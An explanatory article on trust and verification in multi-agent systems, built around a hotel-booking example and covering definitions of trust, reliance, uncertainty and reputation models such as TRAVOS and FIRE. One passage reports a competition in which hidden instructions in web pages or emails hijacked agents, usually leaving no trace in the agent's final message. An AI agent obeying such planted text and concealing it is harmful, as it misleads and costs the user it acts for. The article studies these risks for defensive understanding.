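# Trust in multi-agent systems and why users cannot easily verify their decisions

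## What it means to trust agents that act for you

Trust in multi-agent systems is a subject in computer science that draws on psychology, organisation studies and philosophy. In this field, an agent is software that pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions with little or no step-by-step direction. A multi-agent system consists of several agents whose actions affect one another, whether they cooperate, trade, delegate tasks or compete. The system is open if agents with different owners and aims can join and leave at any time. The user is the person whom an agent acts for and who bears the result. The user usually sees the result and a short account of it but little of the dealings that led to it, so the agents' decisions are hard to check.

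Suppose a user tells a personal agent to book a hotel room for at most 600 euros. The personal agent has no list of free rooms, so it calls a travel company's search agent and gets back three hotels. Each hotel has its own agent, which quotes prices and conditions, and the personal agent bargains with all three. It picks an offer and passes the amount and the payee to a payment agent, which moves the money. The user then gets a message that there is a room for 580 euros. Six agents took part, possibly with six different owners, but the user dealt only with the personal agent.

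### Four relations in one booking

If this user says "I trust it", the sentence could be about any of four relations.

- User to own agent: the user counts on the personal agent to stay under 600 euros, to understand the request as the user meant it, and to give a true report of what it did.
- Agent to agent: the personal agent treats the search agent's list as complete, and the payment agent treats the personal agent's instruction as genuine. The user has no part in this and may not know that it happens.
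- User to the other parties' agents: the hotels' agents work for the hotels. Nobody expects them to look after the user's interests, only to honour the price and conditions they quote.
- User to the platform and its rules: the user counts on whoever runs the marketplace to keep impostors out, say, or to reverse a payment for a room that doesn't exist.

*Trusting Trust in AI Software Engineering Agents* (2026) divides trust in programming agents in nearly the same way: developer to agent, agent to agent, and organisation to system. It has no counterpart to the hotels' agents, presumably because the agents in a development pipeline all work for the same side. Its remark on trust between agents still applies, though. In ChatDev and MetaGPT, which split the work of writing software among agents, one agent's output becomes the next agent's input with little checking of whether it makes sense,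 so "trust" between agents can be nothing more than a lack of checking.

One of the four relations can hold while another fails. Even if the personal agent does everything the user could ask of it, the user may still overpay because the search agent left out a cheaper hotel.

### What the definitions require

The best-known definition of trust from computer science concerns programs trusting other programs. *Trust in multi-agent systems* (Ramchurn, Huynh and Jennings, 2004) defines trust as an agent's belief that "the other party will do what it says it will", or will return a favour for the good of both, even though it has "an opportunity to defect to get higher payoffs". The definition barely covers failures by an agent that has nothing to gain from breaking its word, which are failures of competence. It therefore fits the hotels' agents very well, because a hotel gains if its agent describes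 a room over the bins as a courtyard room. It fits the personal agent less well, unless the company behind that agent earns a commission on certain hotels.

Ramchurn and colleagues also separate trust at the level of individuals from trust at the level of the system. An agent can trust a partner because it believes the partner is honest, based on its own dealings or other agents' reports, or because the rules of the interaction make cheating unprofitable. Their example is the English auction, which has open, rising bids. Bidders can trust it up to a point, since everyone hears the bids and the auctioneer cannot tamper with them, but the auctioneer cannot trust it to reveal what the goods are worth to the bidders, because a bidder does best by going only slightly above the last bid. The same rules can therefore protect only one side. Rules that protect everyone may be less efficient, and Ramchurn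 and colleagues expect agents to keep needing beliefs about each other.

Researchers define trust between people in different ways. In 1988, the sociologist Diego Gambetta proposed that to trust people is to think it probable enough that they will do something beneficial to us, or at least harmless, that we would consider cooperating with them. Castelfranchi and Falcone (2000) quote this definition in *Trust Is Much More than Subjective Probability* in order to argue against it. As an example of Gambetta's definition, suppose the user saves 60 euros if a hotel's agent keeps its word and loses 240 if it doesn't. If p is the probability that the agent keeps its word, dealing with it pays on average only when 60p > 240(1 − p), that is, when p is above 0.8.

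Castelfranchi and Falcone object that the number leaves out what a person most needs to know. If trust were only a probability, they concede, the word would be redundant. But people act on the reasons behind the probability, especially whether they doubt the other party's competence or its willingness. A hotel's agent that misreads dates one time in five and another that lies about its rooms one time in five both score 0.8. A user can sensibly repeat the dates to the first agent, but gains very little by asking the second one again about its rooms.

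*An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) treats risk as central to trust, which it defines as "the willingness of a party to be vulnerable to the actions of another party", in the expectation that the other will do something important to the first, and regardless of whether the first can monitor or control the other. By this definition, neither predictability nor cooperation is enough for trust. A boss who reliably punishes whoever brings bad news is predictable, but employees don't trust that boss with bad news. Employees may also cooperate with a colleague they distrust if a manager will punish any foul play. Similarly, if the payment agent in the hotel booking holds the money until check-in, the user can deal with a hotel without trusting it much, but is then vulnerable to the payment agent instead.

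The standard reference on trust in machines is Lee and See's *Trust in automation* (2004), a review of research on autopilots, process control and similar equipment. Lee and See define trust as "the attitude that an agent will help achieve an individual's goals" where there is uncertainty and the individual is vulnerable. An "agent" can be a person or a machine. In their account, beliefs about a machine shape this attitude, the attitude shapes an intention, and the intention leads to reliance if nothing prevents it. Obstacles include lack of time and the effort of switching the machine on, and people who are confident of their own skill tend to do the job by hand. Whether someone relies on a machine is therefore weak evidence of what that person thinks of it.

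Lee and See also divide the evidence that trust can be based on into performance (what the machine has done so far), process (how it works) and purpose (what its designers built it for). A user may have some evidence of each kind about their personal agent, but may know nothing about an unfamiliar hotel's agent except its purpose, which is to sell rooms.

### Can one trust a machine, or only rely on it?

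All of these definitions let a person trust a thing if it behaves in the right way, except perhaps that of Mayer and colleagues, which concerns a party that seems to act with a will of its own. Many philosophers think trust requires more than this. Their argument starts from a distinction the philosopher Annette Baier drew in 1986. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust*, Baier held that trust can be betrayed, whereas mere reliance can only be disappointed. People rely on alarm clocks, for example, but don't feel betrayed when one breaks. Baier explains this by saying that to trust is to rely on someone's goodwill, which a clock doesn't have.

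Later accounts of trust replace goodwill with other conditions, but machines often fail those too. *Limits of trust in medical AI* (2025) cites Russell Hardin, who holds that a person who trusts must believe the other party has taken their interests into account, and Karen Jones, who holds that the trusted party must be moved by the thought that someone is counting on them. On the paper's view, software meets neither condition. *What Can Robots Teach Us About Trust and Reliance* (2025) is stricter still. It holds that betrayal requires both self-interest and an intention to harm, so a robot that malfunctions, or that its owner overrated, can disappoint people but cannot betray them.

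*In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) makes the fullest case against trusting machines, and it considers three kinds of accounts of trust. Affective accounts require the trusted party to have emotions, and normative accounts require that others can hold it responsible. AI meets neither requirement. It does satisfy the rational account, which treats trust as a prediction about behaviour, but Ryan replies that this account describes reliance, not trust. *In AI We Trust* also warns that calling AI trustworthy diverts responsibility from the people who develop and use it. For example, if the personal agent spends 900 euros and its user says "my agent let me down", the complaint leaves out the company that built the agent.

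Nguyen, in *Trust as an Unquestioning Attitude*, accepts Baier's test but argues that objects can pass it. Climbers speak of trusting a rope, and when it fails them they feel something much sharper than disappointment. Nguyen argues that people trust a thing when they rely on it and have stopped asking whether it will hold. Someone crossing a muddy field full of gopher holes relies on the ground but doesn't trust it, because they keep asking whether it will hold. When people stop asking, the thing becomes part of their own functioning, so its failure feels like a failure of their own hands or memory. Nguyen offers this as one form of trust alongside trust between people, and doesn't claim that a rope deserves moral blame.

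Nguyen gives two reasons to reject the objection that anyone who feels betrayed by a phone is really angry with its manufacturer. First, some technology, including machine learning, has developed beyond its makers' ability to understand or control it. Second, trust is often about a particular object. A climber with an old rope wants to know what that rope has been through, and the maker's good intentions are irrelevant.

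Goodwill is also less widely accepted than it was as the mark of trust between people. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, we trust strangers without assuming that they wish us well, and a confidence trickster relies on the victim's goodwill without trusting the victim. On Katherine Hawley's alternative account, which Nguyen describes, trusting people means believing that they have made a commitment and relying on them to keep it. A quoted room price looks much like a commitment, but one made by the hotel, which would have to answer for breaking it.

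In an experiment that Lee and See describe, participants ran a simulated pasteurisation plant and could hand control of a pump to an automatic controller or to another operator. The "other operator" was actually the same controller. Trust fell quickly in both conditions when the pump ran badly. But participants' willingness to delegate to the supposed human also depended on how trustworthy they thought they appeared, which made no difference when they were delegating to the automatic controller.

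Ryan seems to be right that when an agent fails, some person or company has to answer for it, whatever one calls the user's attitude toward the agent. Both camps would want the same evidence before accepting the 580-euro room. For that decision, it is enough to define trust as the belief that another party will do what it undertook to do, even though it could do otherwise. Nguyen's sense of trust, an attitude of no longer checking, still helps describe what happens to users over time.

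### Trust, reliance and verification

Reliance means acting on an agent's work, regardless of what the user believes about the agent. A user may rely on a payment agent without trusting it because the hotel accepts no other. Another user may trust their personal agent but still book by hand because they have no time to set the agent up.

Verification means using evidence to check whether a particular action or result was correct and authorised. These are separate tests, because a room at 640 euros might be the best value in the city even though the agent had no authority to book it. To verify the 580-euro booking, the user might confirm it directly with the hotel, compare the card statement with the quote, and read the cancellation terms.

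Philosophers often hold that someone who checks does not trust, or does not fully trust. *The Ethics and Epistemology of Trust*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, raises the possibility that past some threshold of vigilance a person no longer really trusts. *When Monitoring Facilitates Trust* discusses parents who watch their babysitter over a remote video feed, where the natural reaction is to deny that they trust the babysitter. Mayer and colleagues treat trust and checking as separate questions, because on their definition a person can be willing to be vulnerable whether or not monitoring is possible. Their view is more convenient for software, since checking a booking agent's work does not insult it, and a user can believe that the agent is reliable and still check the expensive bookings.

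Checking also shows whether trust had good grounds. *On the Need to Rethink Trust in AI Assistants for Software Development* (2025) borrows a distinction from philosophy between justified trust, which rests on good evidence, and well-grounded trust, which is placed in something that is actually trustworthy. Trust can be one without the other. For example, a user who picked an excellent agent because its icon looked friendly has well-grounded trust without justification, and may pick the next agent the same way.

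### Why more trust is not the aim

Users should aim for appropriate reliance, which means relying on an agent when it is right and not when it is wrong. Lee and See describe failures from both too much and too little reliance, which they follow earlier work in calling misuse and disuse. In a case of misuse, the crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not step in when the automated navigation malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. In a case of disuse, operators in some paper mills rejected automatic controllers, putting the benefits of automation at risk.

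| | User accepts | User rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent is right | Appropriate: the user gets a sound booking | Disuse: the user loses a sound booking and does the work again |
| Agent is wrong | Misuse: the user pays for a bad or unauthorised booking | Appropriate: the user stops the error |

More trust moves users from the right-hand column to the left in both rows, which helps when a booking is sound and does harm when it is bad. Conversational agents make it easy to increase trust without improving the bookings, because, as *Open Challenges and Opportunities in Human-Agent Systems* (2026) points out, software can produce confident and warm language whether or not it is competent. An agent can also mislead a user without saying anything false. For example, a hotel's agent can mention the pool and the breakfast but leave out the building site next door.

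Lee and See observe that people monitor a machine less once they trust it, so their trust may keep growing while occasional faults go unnoticed.

Even a perfectly accurate opinion of the agent doesn't get a user onto the right diagonal of the table. Suppose the personal agent makes 100 bookings and gets 90 right. Each wrong booking the user accepts costs 200 euros, and each rejection, right or wrong, costs 10 euros' worth of time. A user who accepts everything makes the right call 90 times and loses 2,000 euros. A user who rejects everything makes the right call only 10 times but loses 1,000 euros. A third user rejects 8 of the 10 wrong bookings and mistakenly rejects 7 of the 90 right ones. That makes 91 right calls, only one more than accepting everything, but the loss is just 550 euros. All three users may agree that the agent is right nine times in ten, but the third saves 1,450 euros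 over the first, before the cost of any checking, by knowing something about the individual bookings.

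## Listing what is uncertain before delegating

To reject only the wrong bookings, a user needs some idea of what causes them. Some causes would exist with any software, others come from language models, and a few appear only when several agents share a job.

### Dealing with strangers' agents

Ramchurn and colleagues describe four features of open systems that leave agents unsure about one another. One is that agents have different owners, so the most plausible design is for each agent to pursue its own owner's gain. This is clear for the hotels' agents but less clear for the search agent, because the travel company may charge hotels for a place on its list. If the company publishes its fees, the user can learn who pays whom, but not whether a fee changed this particular list.

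Agents can also leave and return under a new identity. Ramchurn and colleagues describe a seller that delivers poor goods, leaves as soon as it is paid, and rejoins with a clean record. A hotel's agent with no complaints against it could therefore belong to an honest newcomer or to a cheat who has rejoined. The account's age helps a little in telling them apart, and a marketplace can make new identities harder to obtain.

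Agents also differ in ability. Two search agents may both offer to find every free room in the city while one of them uses last night's list. The user can easily check this by running both for the same dates and looking for a hotel that they know has rooms.

Finally, agents may deal with each other under many different rules, which affect who gets what. Ramchurn and colleagues contrast eBay, where the last highest bidder wins, with the Vickrey auction, which gives the goods to whoever values them most. Bidders in a Vickrey auction submit sealed bids and the winner pays the second-highest bid, so nobody gains by bidding less than the goods are worth to them. In the hotel booking, a rule that let hotels withdraw a quote until the payment cleared would make the 580 euro price much less firm than it looks. Users can read such rules in advance if they know which marketplace the agent will use.

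With full information about the others, an agent could work out the probability of each outcome and its own best reply to every move. Ramchurn and colleagues argue that this is impossible in practice because the agents and the system that enforces the rules have limited computing power and storage, and the channels between them have limited bandwidth and speed. Hardware has improved greatly since their 2004 paper, but a hotel's agent still has no reason to reveal its lowest price, and rooms sell while a personal agent is still asking questions.

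### Agents that run on language models

A personal agent today usually runs on a language model, a program trained on vast amounts of text, so it can take requests in ordinary sentences, which leave things out. "Book a hotel room for at most 600 euros" leaves out the number of guests, the part of the city, and whether the limit includes tax. *Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (2026) calls a request underspecified when its words and the available context don't settle which actions the user wants. An agent that acts on such a request has to make assumptions. The hotel request might be complete for an agent that has the user's calendar and last ten bookings.

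Wen, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *How Specific Do I Need to Be?*, measured how such gaps affect agents that search the web and write research reports. They collected cases in which junior researchers had reworded a request after a disappointing answer. In 176 of 203 cases, the final wording contained information missing from the first. They then removed the same kinds of detail from test questions. When all of it was removed, the best agent's score on one set of questions fell from 0.84 to 0.33. The other agents' citations still supported their claims about as well as before, so good sourcing does not show that an agent has understood the request. The agents asked the user for clarification in at most 18% of runs, and more often showed no sign of noticing the gap. *LHAW* (2026) likewise concludes that agents lack a robust way to recognise missing information or to judge when asking the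 user is worth the interruption.

This is the only uncertainty that a user can reduce alone, by writing a longer request. Wen and colleagues found that missing scope (time, place, population) and vague terms usually did more harm than missing preferences, which suggests starting with the dates, the district and the number of guests. Their ranking comes from research questions, though. When booking a hotel room, failing to mention a wish for free cancellation could cost the user more than any other omission.

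Agents may also behave differently when they get the same request twice. In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) ran 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. The tasks included airline customer service, where agents change bookings and issue refunds. They turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' output wherever they could. To score consistency, they took the share p of successful runs on each task and averaged (2p − 1)² over the tasks. A task scores 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds four times in five, and 0.04 if it succeeds three times in five.

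Consistency by this measure was low for every model. Over 24 months, overall reliability had improved only slightly, while accuracy had risen much more. Many models also did worse when the researchers reworded an instruction without changing its meaning. In the airline tasks, the most common rule violation was a wrong charge or refund. A user who likes how an agent handled one booking has therefore learned fairly little about how it will handle the next.

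Users would learn more from several trial runs. *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* (2026) repeated identical requests and found that agents mostly used the same tools in the same order (0.87 on a scale up to 1), but varied more in the values they entered (0.69). Agents with steady steps succeeded 90.2% of the time, compared with 61.2% for those with unsteady steps, while varying values made no significant difference. Varying values could still matter to a user when the value is a date or an amount of money.

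Agreement between runs also does not prove that an agent is right. In *When Agents Disagree With Themselves* (2026), models that behaved consistently on a hard question still gave a wrong answer in 52 of 61 cases. Hard questions were those the models got right less than 40% of the time, so a high error rate is expected, but the result does show that an agent can repeat a mistake consistently.

What the user learns from trial runs can also become outdated. The company behind a personal agent often rents its model from a provider, and *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) notes that providers may modify a model for safety, cost or infrastructure reasons, often without notice. In *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) looked for such changes at 189 endpoints, the addresses where other software can access providers' models. Every hour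 for more than four months, they sent each endpoint the single letter "x" and recorded the probabilities the model assigned to possible starts of its reply. A lasting shift in those probabilities means that something has changed, though it could be the hardware rather than the model.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or a little under one per endpoint per year. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, while endpoints from Fireworks, another provider, averaged 2.2 a year. The researchers reported contacting four providers; two didn't reply and two said they couldn't share details. If all six agents in the hotel booking ran on endpoints with the average rate, the user would face about five unexplained changes a year.

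A model's name doesn't establish exactly what is running. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) points out that a provider may keep a model's dated label, and regard it as the same model, while its configuration drifts. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) cites routing errors that affected up to 16% of requests. In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) examined nine model providers and found none that let outsiders confirm that the model it serves is the one in its published safety tests. None of the seven with a chatbot disclosed which dated version was answering. Better evidence is technically possible, since the hosting company Replicate labels each version with a code computed from its contents, which anyone can compare later. Without such evidence, a hotel customer can only repeat a few standard requests now and then to look for changes.

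Text from outsiders also adds uncertainty, because a language model reads a hotel's description the same way it reads the user's request. In *A Cue's Hidden Price*, Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026) showed models two matched products, added one sentence of sales talk to one of them, and raised that product's price until the models chose it only half the time. Six such sentences each won at least 95% of trials at equal prices, but the price increase needed to cancel their effect ranged from 1.6% to 21.4%. If the strongest sentence worked as well for hotels, an agent would be as likely to choose a room with it at 583 euros as an identical room without it at 480.

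The products were headphones and coffee machines, and the models included older ones such as GPT-4o, so that figure can't be applied directly to a hotel booking. Buecheler and colleagues also warn that not all of the extra price is bias, because a claim that thousands of customers chose a product is informative if true. But one of the larger premiums came from telling a model how many buyers keep a product instead of how many return it, which conveys the same fact.

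The marketplace can steer agents without any sales talk. *CAVEAT* (2026) studies result order, badges, default selections and when a fee appears, while keeping the products and prices the same and all the information true. Even an agent that could spot every lie could still be steered in these ways.

Outsiders can also hide instructions in a web page or an email. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report a competition in which 464 people tried this on 13 models. Attacks succeeded against every model, in 0.5% to 8.5% of attempts depending on the model. The attackers knew more about their targets than real ones usually would, so these rates are an upper bound for attacks of this kind, and they don't measure how often such attacks happen. To count as successful, an attack generally had to leave no clue in the agent's final message.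 A user whose agent had followed such an instruction might therefore get the same message about a room for 580 euros.

### What appears only in groups

Suppose the search agent lists a single room when the user needs a double. The personal agent may pass the error on or correct it. *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) adds that the next agent can also replace a correct answer with a wrong one. Passing along more context doesn't clearly help. *Hallucination Cascade* (2026) observes that it lets later agents refine earlier work but also carries early errors forward.

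Testing only the final result doesn't show whether the agents in a chain made no errors or a later agent happened to repair earlier ones. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) therefore measured how individual agents respond to errors in what they receive, and used this to predict how errors would spread through the system. Their predictions had a rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured results, compared with 0.47 for a direct statistical fit. A company that runs all the agents in a chain could do the same, but the user in the hotel example can't because the hotels' agents belong to someone else.

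An agent can leave out part of what the user meant even when everything it passes on is true. For example, "two quiet nights near the station" may reach the hotel's agent as "two nights near the station". An agent may also act on wishes the user no longer holds. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) turned tasks with checkable answers into conversations where the user revises the request before the agent acts. The average score fell from 0.476 to 0.384 as users withdrew or replaced more of their wishes. On another test, keeping an explicit list of the current requirements raised the score from 0.367 to 0.467. A user who has changed their mind twice would do well to write out the whole request again.

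Small losses add up over a chain of handoffs. The hotel booking has five, counting only the dealings with the winning hotel: the personal agent sends the request to the search agent, gets back a list, sends an enquiry to the hotel's agent, gets back a quote, and passes the amount and the payee to the payment agent. Suppose each handoff preserves the user's intent with probability 0.95. If success at one handoff doesn't affect success at another, the probability that all five preserve it is 0.95⁵, or about 0.77, so about 23 bookings in 100 would lose some of that intent. For the whole chain to reach 0.95, each handoff would need about 0.99.

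*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) gives the loss over k handoffs as 1 − (1 − ε)^k, where ε is the loss at each handoff. If ε is 0.03, the loss is about 14.1% over five handoffs and 26.3% over ten. Its remedy is to give each agent no more authority than the one before it had. If the personal agent may spend up to 600 euros, the payment agent may spend no more than that. This limits the damage from a misunderstanding but doesn't prevent one, so the payment agent could still pay 600 euros for the wrong week.

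Real handoffs are unlikely to be independent, and the true figure could be higher or lower than 0.77. It is higher if the failures share a cause. For example, when all the agents run on the same model and misread the same ambiguous date, their failures fall on the same few bookings. If the failures overlap completely, 95 bookings in 100 come through intact, although agents that make the same mistakes are also unlikely to catch each other's. Repairs also raise the figure. If each agent that received a damaged request restored it half the time, about 91 in 100 would be intact after the fifth handoff.

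The figure is lower if one handoff makes the next one harder. A personal agent that shortens "1 to 3 June" to "early June" is still accurate, but it makes an error by the hotel's agent more likely. If such vagueness cut the probability of preserving the intent to 0.90 at each of the four later handoffs, all five would preserve it in only about 62 bookings in 100. Tests that gave each agent a clear, complete message would still show 0.95 per handoff.

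Some effects come from the market as a whole. In *Magentic Marketplace* (2025), a simulated market where assistant agents buy from businesses' agents, assistants that received more search results made worse choices. The paper suggests that they started more conversations with unsuitable businesses and then tended to accept early proposals, which were often poor. It also says the simulation's design may partly explain the effect. A test that offered the personal agent one good hotel and one bad one would not have revealed it.

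Sellers' agents also respond to buyers' agents. *Toolflation* (2026) set up a market for software tools with equal prices and no vendor names, so sellers could compete only through descriptions of up to 300 characters. The sellers' agents spontaneously tuned their descriptions to appeal to the buyers' agents, which distorted the market even though each buyer might have chosen sensibly given what it read. Raza, Sapkota and colleagues (2025) similarly note in *TRiSM for Agentic AI* that being able to interpret one agent doesn't mean being able to interpret the system. Simulating whole markets and comparing prices over many bookings can give some warning of such effects.

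### When the user could find out

Most of what a user may never learn is what would have happened otherwise, such as which hotel the agents would have chosen without a flattering sentence in one listing. The user books only once, so they have nothing to compare the result with. Much of what they could learn afterwards also depends on whether the agents kept a record.

| Source of uncertainty | Could learn beforehand | Could learn only afterwards | May never learn |
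|---|---|---|---|
| Different owners | Who owns and pays each agent, if published | Which hotels the search agent listed | Whether a fee shaped the list |
| Changed identities | Age of the hotel's account | That the seller has vanished with the money | The owner's earlier names |
| Differing ability | Results of a sample search | Whether the room fits its description | Which better rooms the search missed |
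| Different rules | The marketplace's published terms | Which terms applied to this booking | What other rules would have yielded |
| Incomplete instructions | Gaps the user spots in the request | Assumptions that show in the result | Assumptions that leave no sign |
| Varying behaviour | Spread over several trial runs | What this run did | What another run would have booked |
| Changes of model | The dated version, if disclosed | A shift in answers to standard requests | What the provider changed |
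| Outsiders' text | What the public listing says | An odd choice or payment | Whether one sentence decided it |
| Errors at handoffs | Results of tests with planted errors, if the operator shares them | Errors that reach the booking | Errors that a later agent repaired |
| Loss of intent | The limits attached to the request | A mismatch between room and request | Wishes dropped without visible effect |
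| Joint behaviour | Results of market simulations | Price patterns over many bookings | The effect on this one booking |

A user can resolve some of the listed uncertainties before committing to a booking, with extra work. If the personal agent prepares the booking three times before any payment, the user learns how much its choices vary. This takes two extra runs and the time to compare three hotels.

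## Choosing which agents to deal with

Trial runs show how the user's own agent behaves, but not whether a hotel will honour its quote. To rely on a quote, the personal agent needs either evidence about each hotel's agent or a marketplace whose rules leave little to gain from cheating. Ramchurn and colleagues call the first individual-level trust and the second system-level trust, and their survey covers methods for both.

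### Rules that make cheating unprofitable

The Vickrey auction, whose rules reward honest bids, also works when sellers compete for a buyer. Each hotel's agent submits one sealed price, the lowest price wins, and the winner receives the second-lowest price. Suppose the lowest prices the three hotels can accept are 520, 560 and 590 euros. If all three quote those prices, the 520-euro hotel wins and receives 560. It would have earned no more by quoting 550, and by quoting 570 it would have lost the booking. If it had quoted 500 and a rival had quoted 510, it would have had to sell the room for 510, which is less than it can accept.

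This works only if the auctioneer is honest, because the bids are sealed and nobody else can check the second price. Ramchurn and colleagues point out that an auctioneer selling goods can invent a second-highest bid just below the winning one and charge the winner that amount. Similarly, a marketplace that earns commission from hotels could report a second price of 595 euros instead of 560, and the user would overpay by 35 euros. A scheme by Hsu and Soo, which the survey describes, picks a bidder at random as auctioneer and lets the winner and the runner-up check the encrypted bids afterwards.

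Bidders can also collude. If the 560-euro hotel agrees to quote 599, the winner receives 590 instead of 560, and the two hotels can share the extra 30 euros. Brandt's protocol makes this harder by spreading the price calculation across the bidders, but it takes a lot of computing when there are many bidders.

Even an auction that nobody can rig covers only the price. A hotel can bid honestly and then provide a worse room than it promised, so the personal agent still needs to estimate how likely each hotel is to deliver what it sold.

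### Estimating reliability from past bookings

An agent can learn from its own dealings with a partner, ask others about theirs, or reason about the partner's motives and abilities. Its own dealings are the most relevant evidence, but Ramchurn and colleagues note that a few encounters are not enough to establish trust. A user who travels twice a year rarely meets the same hotel's agent again. Most of the evidence therefore has to come from reputation, an estimate of an agent's future conduct based on others' reports of its past conduct.

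Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, turn such reports into a probability. Let p be the unknown probability that a hotel's agent delivers what it promised. With no information, the method treats every value of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely. For any given p, the probability of a particular sequence of r good and s bad bookings is p^r (1 − p)^s. By Bayes' rule, the plausibility of each value of p after seeing that record is proportional to the same expression. Statisticians call the resulting curve a beta distribution, and its average is the expected reliability:

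∫ p · p^r (1 − p)^s dp ÷ ∫ p^r (1 − p)^s dp, with both integrals running from 0 to 1.

Since ∫ p^a (1 − p)^b dp = a! b! / (a + b + 1)!, this simplifies to (r + 1)/(r + s + 2), which is the share of good bookings after adding one imaginary good booking and one imaginary bad booking to the record.

The estimate alone doesn't show how much evidence it rests on. Teacy, Patel and colleagues (2006), in *TRAVOS*, therefore add a measure of confidence, the probability that the true p lies within a chosen margin of the estimate. For three hotels with different records and a margin of 0.1, the figures are:

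| Hotel | Record | Expected reliability | Range with 95% probability | Confidence (within 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New | None | 0.50 | 0.03 to 0.98 | 20% |
| Small | 8 good, 2 bad | 0.75 | 0.48 to 0.94 | 58% |
| Large | 80 good, 20 bad | 0.79 | 0.71 to 0.87 | 99% |

The small and the large hotel both kept their word in 80% of bookings, so their estimates are close, but the small hotel could plausibly be excellent or no better than a coin toss. The user who saves 60 euros if a hotel keeps its word and loses 240 if it doesn't should deal only when p is above 0.8. None of the three hotels qualifies, although the large one misses by less than 0.01. For a single booking at fixed stakes, only the expected value matters. The spread shows how much further reports could change an estimate: ten more good ones would raise the small hotel's to 0.86 but the large one's only to 0.81. An agent using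 TRAVOS therefore asks others for their opinions only when its own experience leaves its confidence below a set minimum.

Jøsang and Ismail also give older ratings less weight, since agents change. Each time a new rating arrives, they multiply the weight of every earlier one by a factor λ. If the large hotel's 20 bad bookings were its latest 20, perhaps because it changed hands, setting λ = 0.9 lowers its estimate from 0.79 to 0.18. But this also discounts evidence that is still useful. At λ = 0.9, even a record of thousands of bookings never counts for more than ten at full weight, so the spread stays wide however long a hotel behaves well.

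### Combining several kinds of evidence

Any single source of evidence can run dry. Huynh, Jennings and Shadbolt (2006), in *An integrated trust and reputation model for open multi-agent systems*, built a model called FIRE that draws on four:

- Direct experience: the personal agent's own ratings of its past dealings with this hotel's agent, on a scale from −1 to +1. Newer ratings count more.
- Role-based rules: expectations that the agent's owner writes in advance. For example, a rule might tell the agent to expect slightly lower quality than an ordinary seller promises, and give that belief little influence.
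- Witness reports: ratings from other agents. The personal agent asks acquaintances, and those who have never dealt with the hotel refer it to others, up to a set number of links.
- References: ratings that the hotel's agent has collected from past customers and presents itself, like a job applicant. Digital signatures show who issued them and reveal any tampering.

For each source, FIRE calculates a weighted average of the ratings and a reliability between 0 and 1. With the default settings, the reliability is (1 − 2^(−n)) × (1 − d/2), where n is the total weight of the ratings and d is their average distance from the weighted average. Reliability therefore rises with the amount of evidence and falls when the ratings disagree. FIRE then averages the results from all the sources, weighting each source by its reliability times a fixed importance (2 for direct experience and for rules, 1 for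 witnesses, 0.5 for references).

Suppose the personal agent has never dealt with a certain hotel. A rule with an influence of 0.3 rates the hotel 0.2, three fresh witness reports all rate it 0.4, and five fresh references all rate it a perfect 1. The reliabilities of these sources are about 0.19, 0.88 and 0.97 respectively, and the overall score is 0.52. If the user then stays there and has a terrible time, the agent records a −1. That single rating, with a reliability of 0.5 and an importance of 2, lowers the overall score to −0.03.

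Huynh and colleagues tested FIRE in a simulated market with 100 providers of one service: 10 good, 40 ordinary, 45 bad and 5 that varied at random. Consumers were scattered over a sphere, and those far from a provider got worse service from it. Groups of 500 consumers chose providers with FIRE, with an older central rating system called SPORAS, or at random. Each interaction yielded between −10 and +10 units of benefit. FIRE users started slightly behind SPORAS users, at −0.16 against 0.20, but by the tenth interaction they gained 5.53 on average, compared with 3.62 for SPORAS users.

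FIRE did this with far fewer ratings, using about 3 per evaluation after ten rounds while SPORAS used about 16. Huynh and colleagues attribute the difference to FIRE's separate treatment of direct experience, whereas SPORAS mixed in ratings from consumers who received different service because of their distance from the provider. When providers and consumers were moving, joining, leaving and changing their behaviour at the same time, FIRE still gained between 4 and 5 units, while SPORAS did no better than choosing at random.

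References helped most at the start. At the tenth dealing, users who relied on direct experience and witness reports gained 2.57 without references and 5.89 with them. References were also much quicker to use because they required no search for witnesses. However, the simulation assumed that everyone reports honestly, and a hotel's agent naturally shows its best references. A hotel that keeps its word only 40% of the time still has about 40 genuine good references after 100 bookings. A reference would be more informative if the personal agent also had the hotel's total number of bookings.

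### When raters lie

Raters may lie, for example to help a partner or harm a competitor. Honest customers may also withhold negative ratings. *Distributed Reputation Management for Electronic Commerce* cites findings by Resnick and colleagues that eBay ratings were almost always positive and that buyers' and sellers' ratings of each other were highly correlated, which suggests that people returned favours and took revenge. Huynh (2006), in *Trust and reputation in open multi-agent systems*, later added a model of each reporter's credibility to FIRE.

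TRAVOS weights a rater's report by how the user's own dealings went after that rater's earlier reports. Suppose a rater reports 8 good stays and 2 bad ones at a hotel, which gives an estimated success rate of 0.75. If TRAVOS divides the scale from 0 to 1 into five equal bands, this estimate falls in the band from 0.6 to 0.8. TRAVOS looks up the user's dealings with agents that the rater had placed in the same band. If seven out of ten went well, the beta distribution gives a 54% probability that the true success rate lies in the band. TRAVOS then sets the average and spread 54% of the way from the values it would use with no information to the reported values, so the ten reported stays count as only about three. If only two of the ten dealings had gone well, the reported stays would count for almost nothing.

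Adjusting the spread also prevents a rater from gaining influence by inventing a large number of dealings. In an example from Teacy and colleagues, about 800 dealings support an estimate of 0.66. A single report of 10,000 dealings, half of them bad, would lower the estimate to 0.51 if the agent simply added the counts.

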